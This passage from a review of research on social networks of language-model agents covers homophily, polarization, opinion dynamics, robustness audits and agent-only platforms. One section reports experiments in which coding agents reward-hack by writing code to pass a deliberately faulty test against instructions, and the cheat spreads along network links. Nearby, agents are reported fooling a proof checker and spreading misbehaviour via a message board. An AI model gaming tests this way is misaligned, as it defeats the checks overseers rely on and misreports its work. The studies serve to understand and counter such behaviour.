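A shared preference of this kind led people to sort by type when they could turn partners down. Here a member cannot refuse a newcomer, so the preference gives the favoured group extra links instead.

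An eighth trait may be an extreme case. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had also labelled agents as having "active" or "passive" interests, but they left this trait out of their main results because the models seemed to interpret it differently. Assortativity was 0.28 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.01 for Llama 4 Scout, −0.22 for GPT-4o mini and −0.32 for Claude 3 Haiku. Suppose that every newcomer, active or passive, linked only to active members. Half of all links would then join two active agents and half would cross groups, so S = 1/2. Active agents would have three-quarters of all link ends, so C = 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8, and

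r = (1/2 − 5/8) / (1 − 5/8) = −1/3

Claude 3 Haiku's value is very close to this, so both kinds of agent may simply have preferred active members, rather than seeking out their opposites.

Unequal attraction matters more when links determine who gets to work with whom. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) study unequal attraction among agents that choose their own collaborators. A network has a glass ceiling when members of one group are scarce among the best-connected agents, as minority agents were in the growth models with moderate homophily.

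### Agents that can change their contacts and their minds

Most of what happens in the adaptive voter model cannot happen when traits are fixed and links are permanent. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), agents can change both their traits and their links. A later version, *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, appeared in Nature Communications in October 2026 and added DeepSeek-V3 to the models tested. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint, whose main results used GPT-3.5.

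Each simulation had 1,000 agents and one political issue. Opinions ran over five steps from left to right, with 40% of agents neutral at the start, 20% on each moderate step and 10% at each end. Agents began in a ring-like network with an average of four contacts each, placed without regard to opinion. They then repeated three stages:

1. Each agent writes a short message in support of its current opinion.
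2. It sees the opinion and message of a contact, and the prompt asks, "Would you enjoy continue sharing your thoughts with that person?" If the answer is no, the agent gets a random new partner. It then writes a message to persuade whichever partner it has.
3. It reads the messages from its contacts and again picks one of the five opinions.

The neutral share fell from 40% to 22.5% on party preference, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control. The share of interactions between agents in the same camp, left or right, rose by 157–383%, to between 48.5% and 88.3% depending on the issue. On abortion, the agents sorted into two communities, one on each side. The communities stayed connected, since 7–10% of interactions across the three issues still joined agents from opposing camps.

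Part of this rise would have occurred even if agents had never chosen their partners, so only the excess over the level expected from random contact is homophily. At the start, 30% of agents lean left and 30% lean right, so random contact stays within a camp 0.3² + 0.3² = 18% of the time. This matches the starting level that the reported increases imply. As neutral agents take sides, the level expected from random contact rises. If the two camps are equal in size, it reaches 30% when 22.5% of agents are still neutral and 50% when none are.

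Agents had more contact with their own camp than expected by chance. Assortativity rose above 0 on all three issues, and modularity passed 0.3 on gun control and abortion. But the agents were less selective than a fourfold or fivefold increase in same-camp contact would suggest.

The two camps persisted because agents could choose their partners. When Piao and colleagues kept the starting links fixed or made agents talk to random partners, one side grew to about 75% of the population. This fits the voter models, in which a minority survives if its members separate from the majority before being converted.

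Same-camp clustering and polarization were also weaker when agents rewired their links more slowly. Temperature is a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. At a temperature of 0.5, agents changed only 1.32% of their links per step, less than half the rate at 1.0 or 1.5. Agents that kept their first contacts continued to hear from both sides.

GPT-3.5 agents also drifted to the left, even when two right-leaning agents talked only to each other. Piao and colleagues reduced the drift by having agents check whether their messages and new opinions were consistent with what they had said and read. With this check, the camps became about equally large. In the opinion stage, the check sent back more than 60% of updates for another attempt, and an agent that used up its attempts stayed inactive for that stage. The check may therefore have slowed persuasion as well as reducing the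 drift, and slower persuasion favours separation in the voter models. But the check cannot fully explain the separation, because camps had also formed without it.

### Trying to reunite the camps

Piao and colleagues then tried five ways of reducing polarization on party preference. They measured polarization as the average distance from the neutral opinion. They intervened after 35 steps, when the camps had largely settled, and continued for five more steps.

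| Intervention | What changed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Random contacts | Agents talk to random partners | Reduced it, but only right-leaning agents moved |
| Moderate opponents | Agents receive messages only from moderates on the other side | About 2% lower |
| Seeking variety | Prompts tell agents not to avoid different views when choosing partners | Small |
| Openness | Prompts tell agents not to favour their existing view when reading messages | 11.8% lower |
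| Neutral influencer | Every agent receives neutral messages from one source | 8.8% lower |

Changing the links did less than changing how agents respond to messages. The prompt to seek variety had little effect because it came too late: by then agents had almost stopped changing partners, and the existing links were mostly within camps. (The supplement to the preprint disagrees with the main text here and ranks this prompt among the two most effective interventions.)

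A further experiment on abortion suggests that reducing polarization requires changing both agents' links and their openness, since open-minded agents encounter few opposing views among like-minded contacts. Agents first read about an invented study that linked open-mindedness to success in life, and had to explain why the link might exist. This alone lowered polarization by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. When the same agents also received messages only from the opposing camp, polarization fell clearly, and by more than among agents who received those messages without reading about the study.

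A designer can make agents more open by adding a sentence to their prompts, which cannot be done with people. Five steps is also a short time for new contacts to have an effect. For these reasons, the result does not justify concluding that societies should work on attitudes instead of contacts.

### Choosing contacts by what they write

Online, people usually judge others by their posts and not by a stated position on a scale. Gu, Luo and colleagues, in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, published in 2026, gave agents this kind of information. They took about 1,000 highly active users from each of three sets of real posts: tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, tweets about the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. At each step, one simulated user reads a few posts and writes a new one. With probability p, it then reviews its contacts:

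1. It reads recent posts by its current contacts and picks at most one to unfollow.
2. It reads recent posts by five users it does not follow and picks exactly one to follow.

Each agent sees its own recent posts and the topic, but no label showing which side anyone is on. The prompts also include no instructions about what to look for in a contact.

Gu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps with each of five models and measured how far the simulated networks were from the real ones. They compared the models with random changes and with an equation in which agents drop the contact whose opinion is most distant from their own and follow the candidate whose opinion is closest. The table gives the average error.

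| Measure and topic | Random changes | Equation | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity, vaccines | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.026–0.029 |
| Modularity, Ukraine | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.019–0.023 |
| Modularity, US election | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.016–0.024 |
| Assortativity, vaccines | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.029–0.033 |
| Assortativity, Ukraine | 0.191 | 0.091 | 0.077–0.084 |
| Assortativity, US election | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.006–0.013 |
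| Path length, vaccines | 0.429 | 0.295 | 0.248–0.258 |
| Path length, Ukraine | 0.208 | 0.132 | 0.051–0.068 |
| Path length, US election | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.036–0.044 |

The language models did best in seven of the nine rows. The other two were in the election network, where the equation matched assortativity better and even random changes matched path length better.

This is the strongest test against real networks among these experiments, but it is easier than it looks because the simulations began from real networks and could change only one link per review. The value of p that best reproduced the real network was 0.03 for the election, 0.2 for vaccines and 0.5 for Ukraine, or about 60, 400 and 1,000 reviews in 2,000 steps. Gu and colleagues found these values by comparing simulations with the real networks, so part of the agreement also comes from tuning.

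Predicting individuals was harder. Among users who changed their stance, the models predicted the new one correctly 34–46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three possible stances.

In the vaccine network, more frequent reviews lowered modularity. This could happen even if agents preferred their own side, because the starting network was already divided and replacements came from random users. If the agents' preference was weaker than the sorting already present, each review would dilute that sorting. In a visual comparison, the main communities also moved closer together under GPT-4o mini, while in the real network they stayed apart.

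Final modularity also depended on the source of candidates. In the vaccine network, it was 0.689 with random candidates, 0.711 with contacts of contacts, 0.745 with the users whose posts were most similar in wording, and 0.679 with candidates from the far side of the network. The agents' instructions were the same each time, so a platform that selects the candidates can partly determine how divided the network becomes.

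Gu and colleagues also report that candidates who were contacts of contacts increased "stance polarization" the most, and distant candidates reduced it the most. They define this as the difference between the shares of posts for and against vaccines, which is 0 when a population is evenly divided and 1 when everyone agrees. It therefore measures how much one side dominates, not how far apart the sides are.

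### How much the choice of model matters

Gu and colleagues gave all five models the same prompts, built from choices recorded in one simulation. Pairs of models agreed on whom to unfollow in 58–74% of cases and on whom to follow in roughly 44–55%. They agreed on both choices only about 30% of the time. Agreement on whom to follow was well above the 20% expected from random picks among five candidates.

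The models' stated reasons also differed. GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned emotional tone most, Mistral's emphasized usefulness and moral values, and Qwen's gave more weight to existing relationships than the other models' did. Models commonly dropped contacts whose posts were repetitive or uninformative. The explanations are weak evidence of what drove the choices, because they were generated after each choice and sorted into categories by keyword search.

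Some differences between models come from what each model will write. In an earlier test without real posts, Gu and colleagues gave agents opinion scores on vaccines and had the models turn these into text. ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters. Gemini agents moved towards agreement, partly because Gemini often wrote neutral or supportive posts even when told to oppose vaccines. Piao and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude 3, which answered only about 10% of political prompts, so they left it out. In their simulations, agents using GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama 3 all clustered with others in their own camp, though the Llama 3 agents leaned right and the others left.

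The network one model forms does not reliably predict the network another will form, even when both are homophilic. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, the same prompt about ethnicity gave an assortativity of 0.37 with one model and 0.97 with another.

### Do the prompts invite sorting?

In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, a newcomer reads its own value of one trait and is given only each candidate's value of that trait and number of links. The model may interpret this as an instruction to choose candidates who match its own value. It may also recognize the setup as a study of homophily, a standard topic in social science, and produce the expected result, as human participants sometimes do when they guess the purpose of an experiment.

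Piao and colleagues stress that they built no in-group bias into their system, and their prompts contain no instruction to prefer similar partners. But in the prompts they tell each agent its own opinion and its partner's, describe it as someone who cares about the issue, and ask whether it would enjoy further conversation. They give it almost no other reason to like or dislike its partner, such as humour or shared hobbies.

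The same prompt gave values from 0.01 to 0.98 depending on the trait and the model, and negative values for active and passive interests. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, that any named trait will produce sorting.

The second concerns what models believe about people. To select traits, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked ten other models which attributes people consider when looking for similar others. The models ranked interests first, age second, education third and politics ninth out of 17. If the agents had been acting on similar beliefs about people, education should have sorted the networks more than politics did, but politics had the strongest effect and education one of the weakest. The comparison is imperfect, because mostly larger models gave the rankings, and "active" and "passive" are a poor substitute for shared interests.

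Third, when Piao and colleagues ran their loop on the claim that the Earth is flat, all agents came to reject it strongly within ten steps, so the procedure doesn't produce two camps on every topic. This result is weak evidence about how agents choose partners, however, because agents who all agree have no opposing camp to avoid.

These results don't rule out that a model recognizes the purpose of the study for some traits and not others. This would be most likely for politics, because political sorting is so widely discussed. The problem is less likely in Gu and colleagues' simulations, where agents had to work out each other's views from posts, and sorting there seems to have been weaker. But those simulations also differed in the starting network, the models and the number of changes, so the missing labels may not explain the weaker sorting.

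A cleaner test would vary only how the trait is presented. A profile could list the trait alone, list it among ten other facts, or replace it with a meaningless tag such as K or Q. If agents sorted strongly by K and Q, that would mean the model matches labels regardless of what they stand for. If sorting disappeared with the longer profile, it would have depended on the trait being the only information given about a potential partner.

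The objection is serious if the agents are meant to represent people. Aiello (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, compared agents with people directly, using personas based on respondents to a national American survey. The respondents had reported how much contact they had with Democrats and Republicans, so Aiello could check each persona's generated contacts against a real person's answer.

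Some models separated Democrats and Republicans more than the respondents reported. Others mainly gave personas of either party too little contact with Republicans. Two networks with similar political assortativity could also give the same persona quite different mixes of contacts. A simulation can therefore match a real network on the overall measures Gu and colleagues used but still be wrong about individuals' contacts.

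The objection is weaker if the aim is to predict how AI agents will behave among themselves. A directory that lists a label next to every agent is itself a prompt that names a trait, so agents that match labels will sort themselves when they use it, whether from something like preference or because they take matching to be the task.

### Sorting by base model or protocol

AI agents also have traits that people lack, such as the base model they run on and the protocol they use to communicate. In the experiments by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, Piao and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues, every agent in a network ran on the same model, so the agents could not sort by model.

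Gu and colleagues' comparison suggests one way that agents could begin to cluster by model. DeepSeek and Qwen agreed more often than any other pair, on 74% of unfollow choices and 55% of follow choices. In a mixed population, agents using these two models would tend to follow the same accounts and so have many contacts in common. Triadic closure could then link them to one another, even if they had no preference for their own model and could not tell which model another agent used.

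A communication protocol would instead restrict agents' opportunities to link. Agents without a common protocol cannot link, so a population divided between two incompatible protocols would form at least two components even if its members were willing to link with anyone. Only agents that supported both protocols could connect the two groups.

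## Experiments that set the network and observe language-model agents

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a network on language-model agents by fixing who can talk to whom before the agents start. In theory, having few links between groups can preserve a variety of views and keep errors from spreading, but it can also keep corrections from reaching a group. Researchers have tested the effect on variety of views more often than the effects on errors and corrections.

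### Two models on the same networks

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. This old puzzle, the Ship of Theseus, has no agreed answer, so agents can't converge simply by knowing the facts. Opinions run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and every agent starts at one end or the other. In each of 100 rounds:

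1. Each agent hears an argument from a random neighbour.
2. It accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. Accepting moves its opinion one step towards the neighbour's, and rejecting moves it one step away.
3. After a rejection, the neighbour responds to the agent's reasons and may change its own opinion in the same way.

If the two opinions are already equal, neither changes.

Cau and colleagues built the networks with the growth rule of Karimi and colleagues, in which newcomers favour popular agents and also favour either their own group or the other one, depending on h. They used five values of h, from 0 (all new links cross groups) to 1 (no new links do), and three splits of the population: 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10. In the unequal splits, the minority agreed and the majority disagreed. They ran each setting ten times with each of two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

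With equal groups, Llama agents moved quickly towards mild agreement when h was 0.25 or less, and more slowly at 0.5 and 0.75. At h = 1, several opinions were still present at the end. Gemma agents hardly moved at any level of homophily until Cau and colleagues told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. The 90/10 split shows how much the outcome depended on the model and on this information:

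| Homophily | Llama | Llama, knows neighbours' views | Gemma | Gemma, knows neighbours' views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | Moves to agreement | Moves to agreement | Stays near 90/10 | Minority view grows substantially |
| h = 0.25 to 0.75 | Stays mostly on the disagreeing side | Moves to agreement | Stays near 90/10 | Majority stays dominant |
| h = 1 | Majority stays dominant | Majority stays dominant | Stays near 90/10 | Majority stays dominant |

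The network can explain part of the minority's success at h = 0. Because all new links cross groups, the ten minority agents hold about half of all link ends. If agents gradually averaged their neighbours' opinions, the minority would count for as much as the majority, and everyone would end up near 3, the neutral point. Llama agents went past neutral to agreement, so the rest of the shift must come from the model. Cau and colleagues had given the positive opinion to the minority because earlier work found that language models accept positive opinions more readily. Cross-group links helped Llama agents converge, but largely on the opinion the model was already biased towards.

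Gemma agents behaved more like people who need several contacts before they take up a habit. When most of an agent's neighbours sided with its opponent in the debate, it often moved towards the opponent's view, and almost always did so if that meant moving from disagreement to agreement. When most neighbours shared its view, it seldom moved. Homophily preserves differences well among such agents because it surrounds each one with neighbours who agree with it. Llama agents on the disagreeing side often moved towards agreement even when most of their neighbours also disagreed.

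Each setting used only one network. The ten runs therefore show how much the debates vary on that network, but not whether another network with the same homophily would give the same result. This matters most in the 90/10 split, where moving one or two of the ten minority agents to another position in the network could change what the majority hears.

### Movement at full homophily

At h = 1, Llama agents slowly left both extremes, although no agent should ever move if agents have links only within their own group. All of an agent's neighbours would then start with exactly its opinion, and equal opinions never change under the rules. Cau and colleagues do not explain the movement, and describe the agents in these networks as interacting only with like-minded others.

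The paper's appendix suggests an explanation. The network grows from a small set of agents who are already connected to one another. If this set includes members of both groups, at least one of its links connects the two groups, and that link remains because the growth rule never removes links.

One such link could unsettle a whole group. Suppose a founding agent at 6 accepts an argument from a founding agent at 0 and moves to 5. It now differs from its other neighbours, who are still at 6. One of them may accept its argument and also move to 5, or the first agent may reject one of theirs and move to 4. Disagreement can then spread to agents who never hear from the other side.

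If this is what happened, the networks at h = 1 were connected communities with very few bridges, and the experiment never tested a fragmented network. A mismatch between the published algorithm and the code could also explain the movement. Counting the components of the networks would help settle the question.

### What agents lose on their own

Agents that run on the same model may become more alike without influencing one another. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured this by running every population twice, once as a group and once with each agent rereading only its own earlier replies. They gave 25 agents different roles and opinions and had them discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. A separate model scored the position in each agent's text from −1 to 1.

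The experiment used three networks. In the fully connected network, every agent read every other agent. In the "small-world" network, agents were arranged in a ring and read mostly those nearby. The third network had one block of 12 agents and one of 13, with about four-fifths of links expected to fall within the blocks. The variance of opinions after the first round was 0.573 in all conditions.

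| Condition | Neighbours per agent | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss of variance | Runs with nobody left on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.324 | 44% | – |
| Small-world | 6 | 0.165 | 70% | 12 of 36 |
| Two blocks | 6.4 to 7.1 | 0.097 | 82% | 20 of 36 |
| Fully connected | 24 | 0.075 | 86% | 21 of 36 |

In solo runs, agents lost almost half of their variance, with nearly all of that loss in the second round, so discussion caused only part of the loss seen in groups. Discussion did add to it, as the group ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs.

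The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 among agents on their own. In the 21 runs that ended in complete consensus, every agent was at the same extreme. Repeated averaging cannot produce this result, because it never makes a population more extreme on average. A panel of such agents can therefore end up unanimous and confident even though its members started evenly divided.

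In the two-block network, supporters and opponents were spread almost evenly over both blocks, so there was no difference between the blocks to preserve. The result therefore does not show that communities fail to preserve variety. The division was also mild. Even if the blocks had started on opposite sides, averaging with a fifth of links crossing between them would have reduced the gap to less than 2% of its original size by the tenth round. A test of homophily would need supporters in one block and opponents in the other, with far fewer links between them.

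The small-world network kept more variety than the fully connected one in 24 of 36 comparisons. But its agents had a quarter as many neighbours, so the difference may come from how much they read rather than the pattern of links. The two-block network is a fairer comparison because its agents had about as many neighbours as those in the small-world network, and there the difference was just short of statistical significance.

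### Slowing the loss without changing the links

Fadel and colleagues also tested three changes to the agents' instructions without changing the network. In one, agents wrote a private reply as well as a public one, and in another they had to reason from their own role, such as nurse or shop owner. The third and most effective method hid the names of those who made each argument, grouped the arguments by side, and repeated arguments from a side that had nearly vanished. Each agent answered twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and changed its position only if both answers moved it in the same direction.

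This method left more variance than ordinary discussion in 84 of 108 runs. On average it doubled the final variance from 0.113 to 0.226, still well below the 0.324 of agents on their own. Groups normally lost half their variance by about the third round, and the methods mostly delayed this by about one round. The gains are somewhat uncertain because two of the methods, including the best, guided the agents with the same model that scored the opinions.

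### Reading similar or opposing neighbours

A platform can change what its users read without changing whom they follow. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* by rebuilding an echo-chamber simulation from 2025. They used a fixed network in which a few agents have many links, and varied only which neighbours' opinions each agent saw. In the table, polarization is the variance of opinions, and the last column is the correlation between an agent's opinion and those of its neighbours.

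| Neighbours an agent reads | Final polarization | Correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Those with similar opinions | 2.722 | 0.382 |
| Random ones | 2.431 | 0.447 |
| Those with opposing opinions | 1.796 | 0.412 |

Reading opposing neighbours reduced polarization by about a third compared with reading similar ones, but agents still resembled their neighbours as much as before. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that exposure to opposing views may move whole groups without mixing them. This could produce the observed pattern, because moving every opinion 19% of the way towards the average would reduce polarization by a third without changing the correlation between neighbours' opinions. With only five runs per condition, the small differences in correlation may be due to chance.

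The result also shows that opinions can become less varied without becoming less sorted across the network. Exposure to opposing views narrowed the range of opinions, but neighbours' opinions still predicted an agent's own about as well as they did without it.

Sarangi and colleagues then replaced the direct exchange of opinions with a Twitter-like platform where agents could post, reply, repost and like. The echo chamber remained, but it weakened when they simplified the agents' memory, and the correlation changed sign with another model:

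| Model and memory | Final polarization | Correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, original memory design | 2.990 | 0.411 |
| GPT-4o mini, simpler memory | 2.641 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4o mini, simpler memory and no record of its own past state | 2.391 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, original memory design | 2.605 | −0.110 |

The original finding was therefore reproducible but narrow. Opinions in the Qwen population were still widely spread, but agents no longer resembled their neighbours, and that resemblance is what makes the result an echo chamber.

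### Two robustness audits with different answers

A robustness audit changes one setting of a simulation at a time to see which conclusions survive. Ye, Cao and colleagues published one in May 2026, in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They placed 100 GPT-5.2 agents on a fixed network for 15 rounds. Agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could reply to or repost them. Each agent's stance on AI regulation was permanent, so the audit measured only whose posts agents responded to.

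More homophily in the network led to more homophily in the responses. The assortativity of responses rose from 0.142 in the least homophilous of three networks to 0.287 in the most homophilous. The share of responses within a stance group was 46% in the least homophilous network and 54% in the other two. Ye and colleagues present this as a shift from mostly cross-group contact to an echo chamber. But there were three stance groups, and the reported share and assortativity imply that chance would give about 37% in the least homophilous network, rather than 50%. Its agents therefore already favoured their own group.

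The May audit also varied who held the best-connected positions. This changed the share of responses that stayed within groups, which was highest (76%) when supporters of regulation held those positions, but did not significantly change assortativity. These results are compatible because when one group holds the best-connected positions, more responses stay within groups by chance alone, and assortativity corrects for that.

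In October the same team reported a larger set of tests, with four models and matched pairs of runs, in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Some conclusions reversed. The table shows how much assortativity changed.

| Setting | May, GPT-5.2 | October, GPT-5.2 | October, three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent is active in a round, 0.3 or 0.5 | Not significant | 0.068 | 0.103 to 0.108 |
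| Memory of two or four rounds | Not significant | 0.009, not significant | 0.063 to 0.092 |
| Feed of five or ten posts | 0.030 | 0.001, not significant | 0.008 to 0.015, significant for one |
| Agent's profile in bullet points or prose | Not tested | 0.194 | 0.002 to 0.035, significant for one |

Of the first three settings, only feed size mattered in May. In October it hardly mattered, while the activity rate affected all four models. Matched pairs make small effects easier to detect, which may explain why activity became significant but does not explain why the effect of feed size disappeared for the same model.

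The last row is the most troubling for conclusions about network structure. Rewriting GPT-5.2's profile as prose, with the same information, lowered assortativity by 0.194. That is a larger change than the 0.145 increase from moving from the least to the most homophilous network in the May audit. Under the two profiles, the agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55% of the time.

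Wording had an even larger effect when two agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98% of rounds when their persona was a short paragraph and in 23% when it was a list with the same content. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was about one percentage point.

In the May audit, homophily in the network led to homophily in the interactions, as expected when agents can respond only to their neighbours. The strength of the effect and which other settings matter depend on the model and on details that most researchers would not think to report.

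### Cheating that spreads along links

Agents can also pick up ways of working from one another, including bad ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat on programming tests. Each problem came with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

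Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read its six neighbours' code from the previous round. One agent in each network was a planted cheater, and 64 were planted honest agents who submitted correct code. The remaining 191 ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

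Vaid fixed the links, so cheaters cannot have sought each other out. But the planted cheater did not start all of the cheating. Only its six neighbours, at most 3% of the 191 agents, could have seen its code before the first of these rounds, yet 11% cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Some neighbours may therefore have cheated for the same reason rather than by copying each other.

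Experiments in small teams give clearer evidence of copying, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. When Vaid added one cheat that the system had labelled "accepted" to the team's record, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. A single example was usually enough, so accepted cheats spread more like news than like a habit that needs several contacts. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

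If an agent needs only one example of cheating to start cheating itself, tight clusters should slow the spread. Vaid compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, with networks whose links were placed at random. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but Vaid tested too few networks to be sure of the difference.

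Simple copying from a single source would have produced a much larger gap. In the clustered networks, only 60 agents (24% of the population) are within four steps of the planted cheater, while in a random network with six links per agent, nearly all of them are. The observed gap was probably smaller because many agents who saw a cheat did not copy it, while others began to cheat on their own. Clustering does little to limit the spread of an error that can start in many places at once.

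### Corrections that travel the same way

Warnings sent along links can also reduce cheating. When the 64 honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents posted none. In another experiment, agents saw one cheater among six teammates, and 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

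Timing also mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Rejecting cheats was only a partial remedy, because a rejected solution still shows other agents how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Cutting links between groups would block both the cheat and warnings about it. Vaid did not vary the number of cross-group links, so the experiment does not show which effect would matter more. Isolation should help a group where nobody has cheated yet, but it would leave cheating uncorrected in a group where it has already begun and the agents who recognize the problem are elsewhere.

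In the networks, the habit did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents solved two problems in one conversation. They cheated on the second 70% of the time if the record of the first contained an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if it was empty. When a new agent solved the second problem with only the notes from the first, the rates were 39% and 32%. An agent's memory can therefore affect its behavior as much as its network links do.

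### Shared libraries and message boards

Many agent systems give all their members access to a shared library of work, which makes the links between individual agents much less important. Two groups with no direct contact still belong to the same network component if both read from and write to the library, because anything one agent adds can reach every other agent in two steps.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving mathematical statements on a platform that automatically added every proof that passed its checker to a shared library. After one agent found a way to fool the checker, others looking for useful techniques came across the fraudulent proofs in the library. Separating the agents into groups would not have stopped this unless each group also had its own library.

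Influence is harder to measure when agents choose what to read. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes misbehaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm via a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been more willing to cheat from the start. Selection and influence are confounded in the same way when friends share a habit. Giving a random half of the agents access to the board would separate the two.

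## Records from social platforms populated by AI agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the topic and decided either which agents were linked or which could form links. On a few public platforms, tens of thousands of AI agents post, comment and follow one another for months without a researcher in charge. However, nobody assigned their contacts at random, and it is often unclear who or what controls an account.

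### Following and imitation on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai resembles X (formerly Twitter), except that all its users are language-model agents. Most start with a backstory, a prompt that gives them a personality, and all keep a memory of their past posts and actions. The platform repeatedly prompts each agent to choose an action, such as posting, searching, following or unfollowing. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed about 7 million English posts made by about 32,000 active agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

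Researchers converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its content and averaged these lists for each agent. Two agents have a similarity score near 1, the maximum, if their averages point in nearly the same direction. An algorithm then divided the follow network into communities. On average, agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to random agents outside it.

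Agents may resemble those they follow because they chose similar agents or because they grew alike afterwards. To test for the first explanation, Hashemi and Macy compared each agent's similarity to the agents it followed with its similarity to those it did not, month by month. Similarity to followed agents was higher in every month, by an average factor of 1.91. They describe this as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but the figure is a ratio of similarities, not of probabilities.

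They tested for the second by tracking how similarity changed with the age of a link. Similarity rose about sixfold over a year, so linked pairs must have started at 0.17 or lower. The rise also appeared among 4,805 agents without a backstory, so the wording of the backstories cannot explain it.

Neither test is conclusive. The first works only if similarity is measured from posts written before the link formed. If an agent's average includes later posts, some influence after linking will look like initial similarity. Opportunity also matters. Agents find one another by searching for words and browsing trending topics, so an agent that writes about cats will mostly come across others that do.

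In the second test, dissimilar pairs may have unfollowed each other sooner, which would leave the most similar pairs among the oldest links. The whole population may also have drifted towards one style, since the platform's posts became steadily easier for a detector to recognize as AI-written. Tracking unlinked pairs over the same months would show how much of the rise in similarity was specific to linked pairs. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

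Political sorting on Chirper.ai looks weak or strong depending on the measure. Among 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative agents, assortativity was 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. Yet cross-group links were only 0.34 times as common as expected. Both figures can be right if the expected number comes from group sizes and conservative agents simply had few links. In that case, conservative agents would have held about 5% of link ends despite being 16% of the agents, and this difference would explain most of the shortage of cross-group links without any avoidance between the groups.

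### Why links and behaviour are not enough

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers normally cannot use records of links and behaviour to separate homophily, influence between contacts, and the effect of an agent's own traits on its behaviour. Separating them takes strong assumptions about how the process works, how completely the data describe the agents, or both.

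Linked agents can behave alike even if they don't influence each other. Suppose half of all agents are crypto enthusiasts, who post about tokens in 80% of weeks, while the others do so in 20%. Agents never react to each other, but 90% of links are within groups. If an agent's contact posted about tokens last week, the agent has a 64% chance of doing so this week. If the contact did not, the chance is 36%. Someone who did not know about the two groups could wrongly conclude that contacts influence each other. Within each group, an agent is equally likely to post about tokens whether or not its contact did.

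Recording the trait solves the problem here because only one trait is involved. In practice, researchers would have to record every trait that affects both whom agents link to and what they do. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this generally impossible unless researchers have a high degree of control over data collection. The paper also describes a second source of confusion, since linked agents often share an environment that changes them all.

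Shalizi and Thomas show that influence cannot be identified as a cause just because followers seem to track the agents they follow more closely than those agents track them. They also describe how simple imitation can make a lasting trait look like the cause of a choice. For example, if agents mostly link to others on the same base model and copy an arbitrary slogan from their contacts, the slogan may become common on one model and rare on another, although neither model makes agents more likely to choose it.

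On Chirper.ai, Hashemi and Macy could predict an agent's political leaning better from its backstory and its neighbours' posts and opinions than from its backstory alone. Influence between neighbours would produce this improvement, but so would homophily on traits that the backstory leaves out.

### Who controls the accounts on Moltbook

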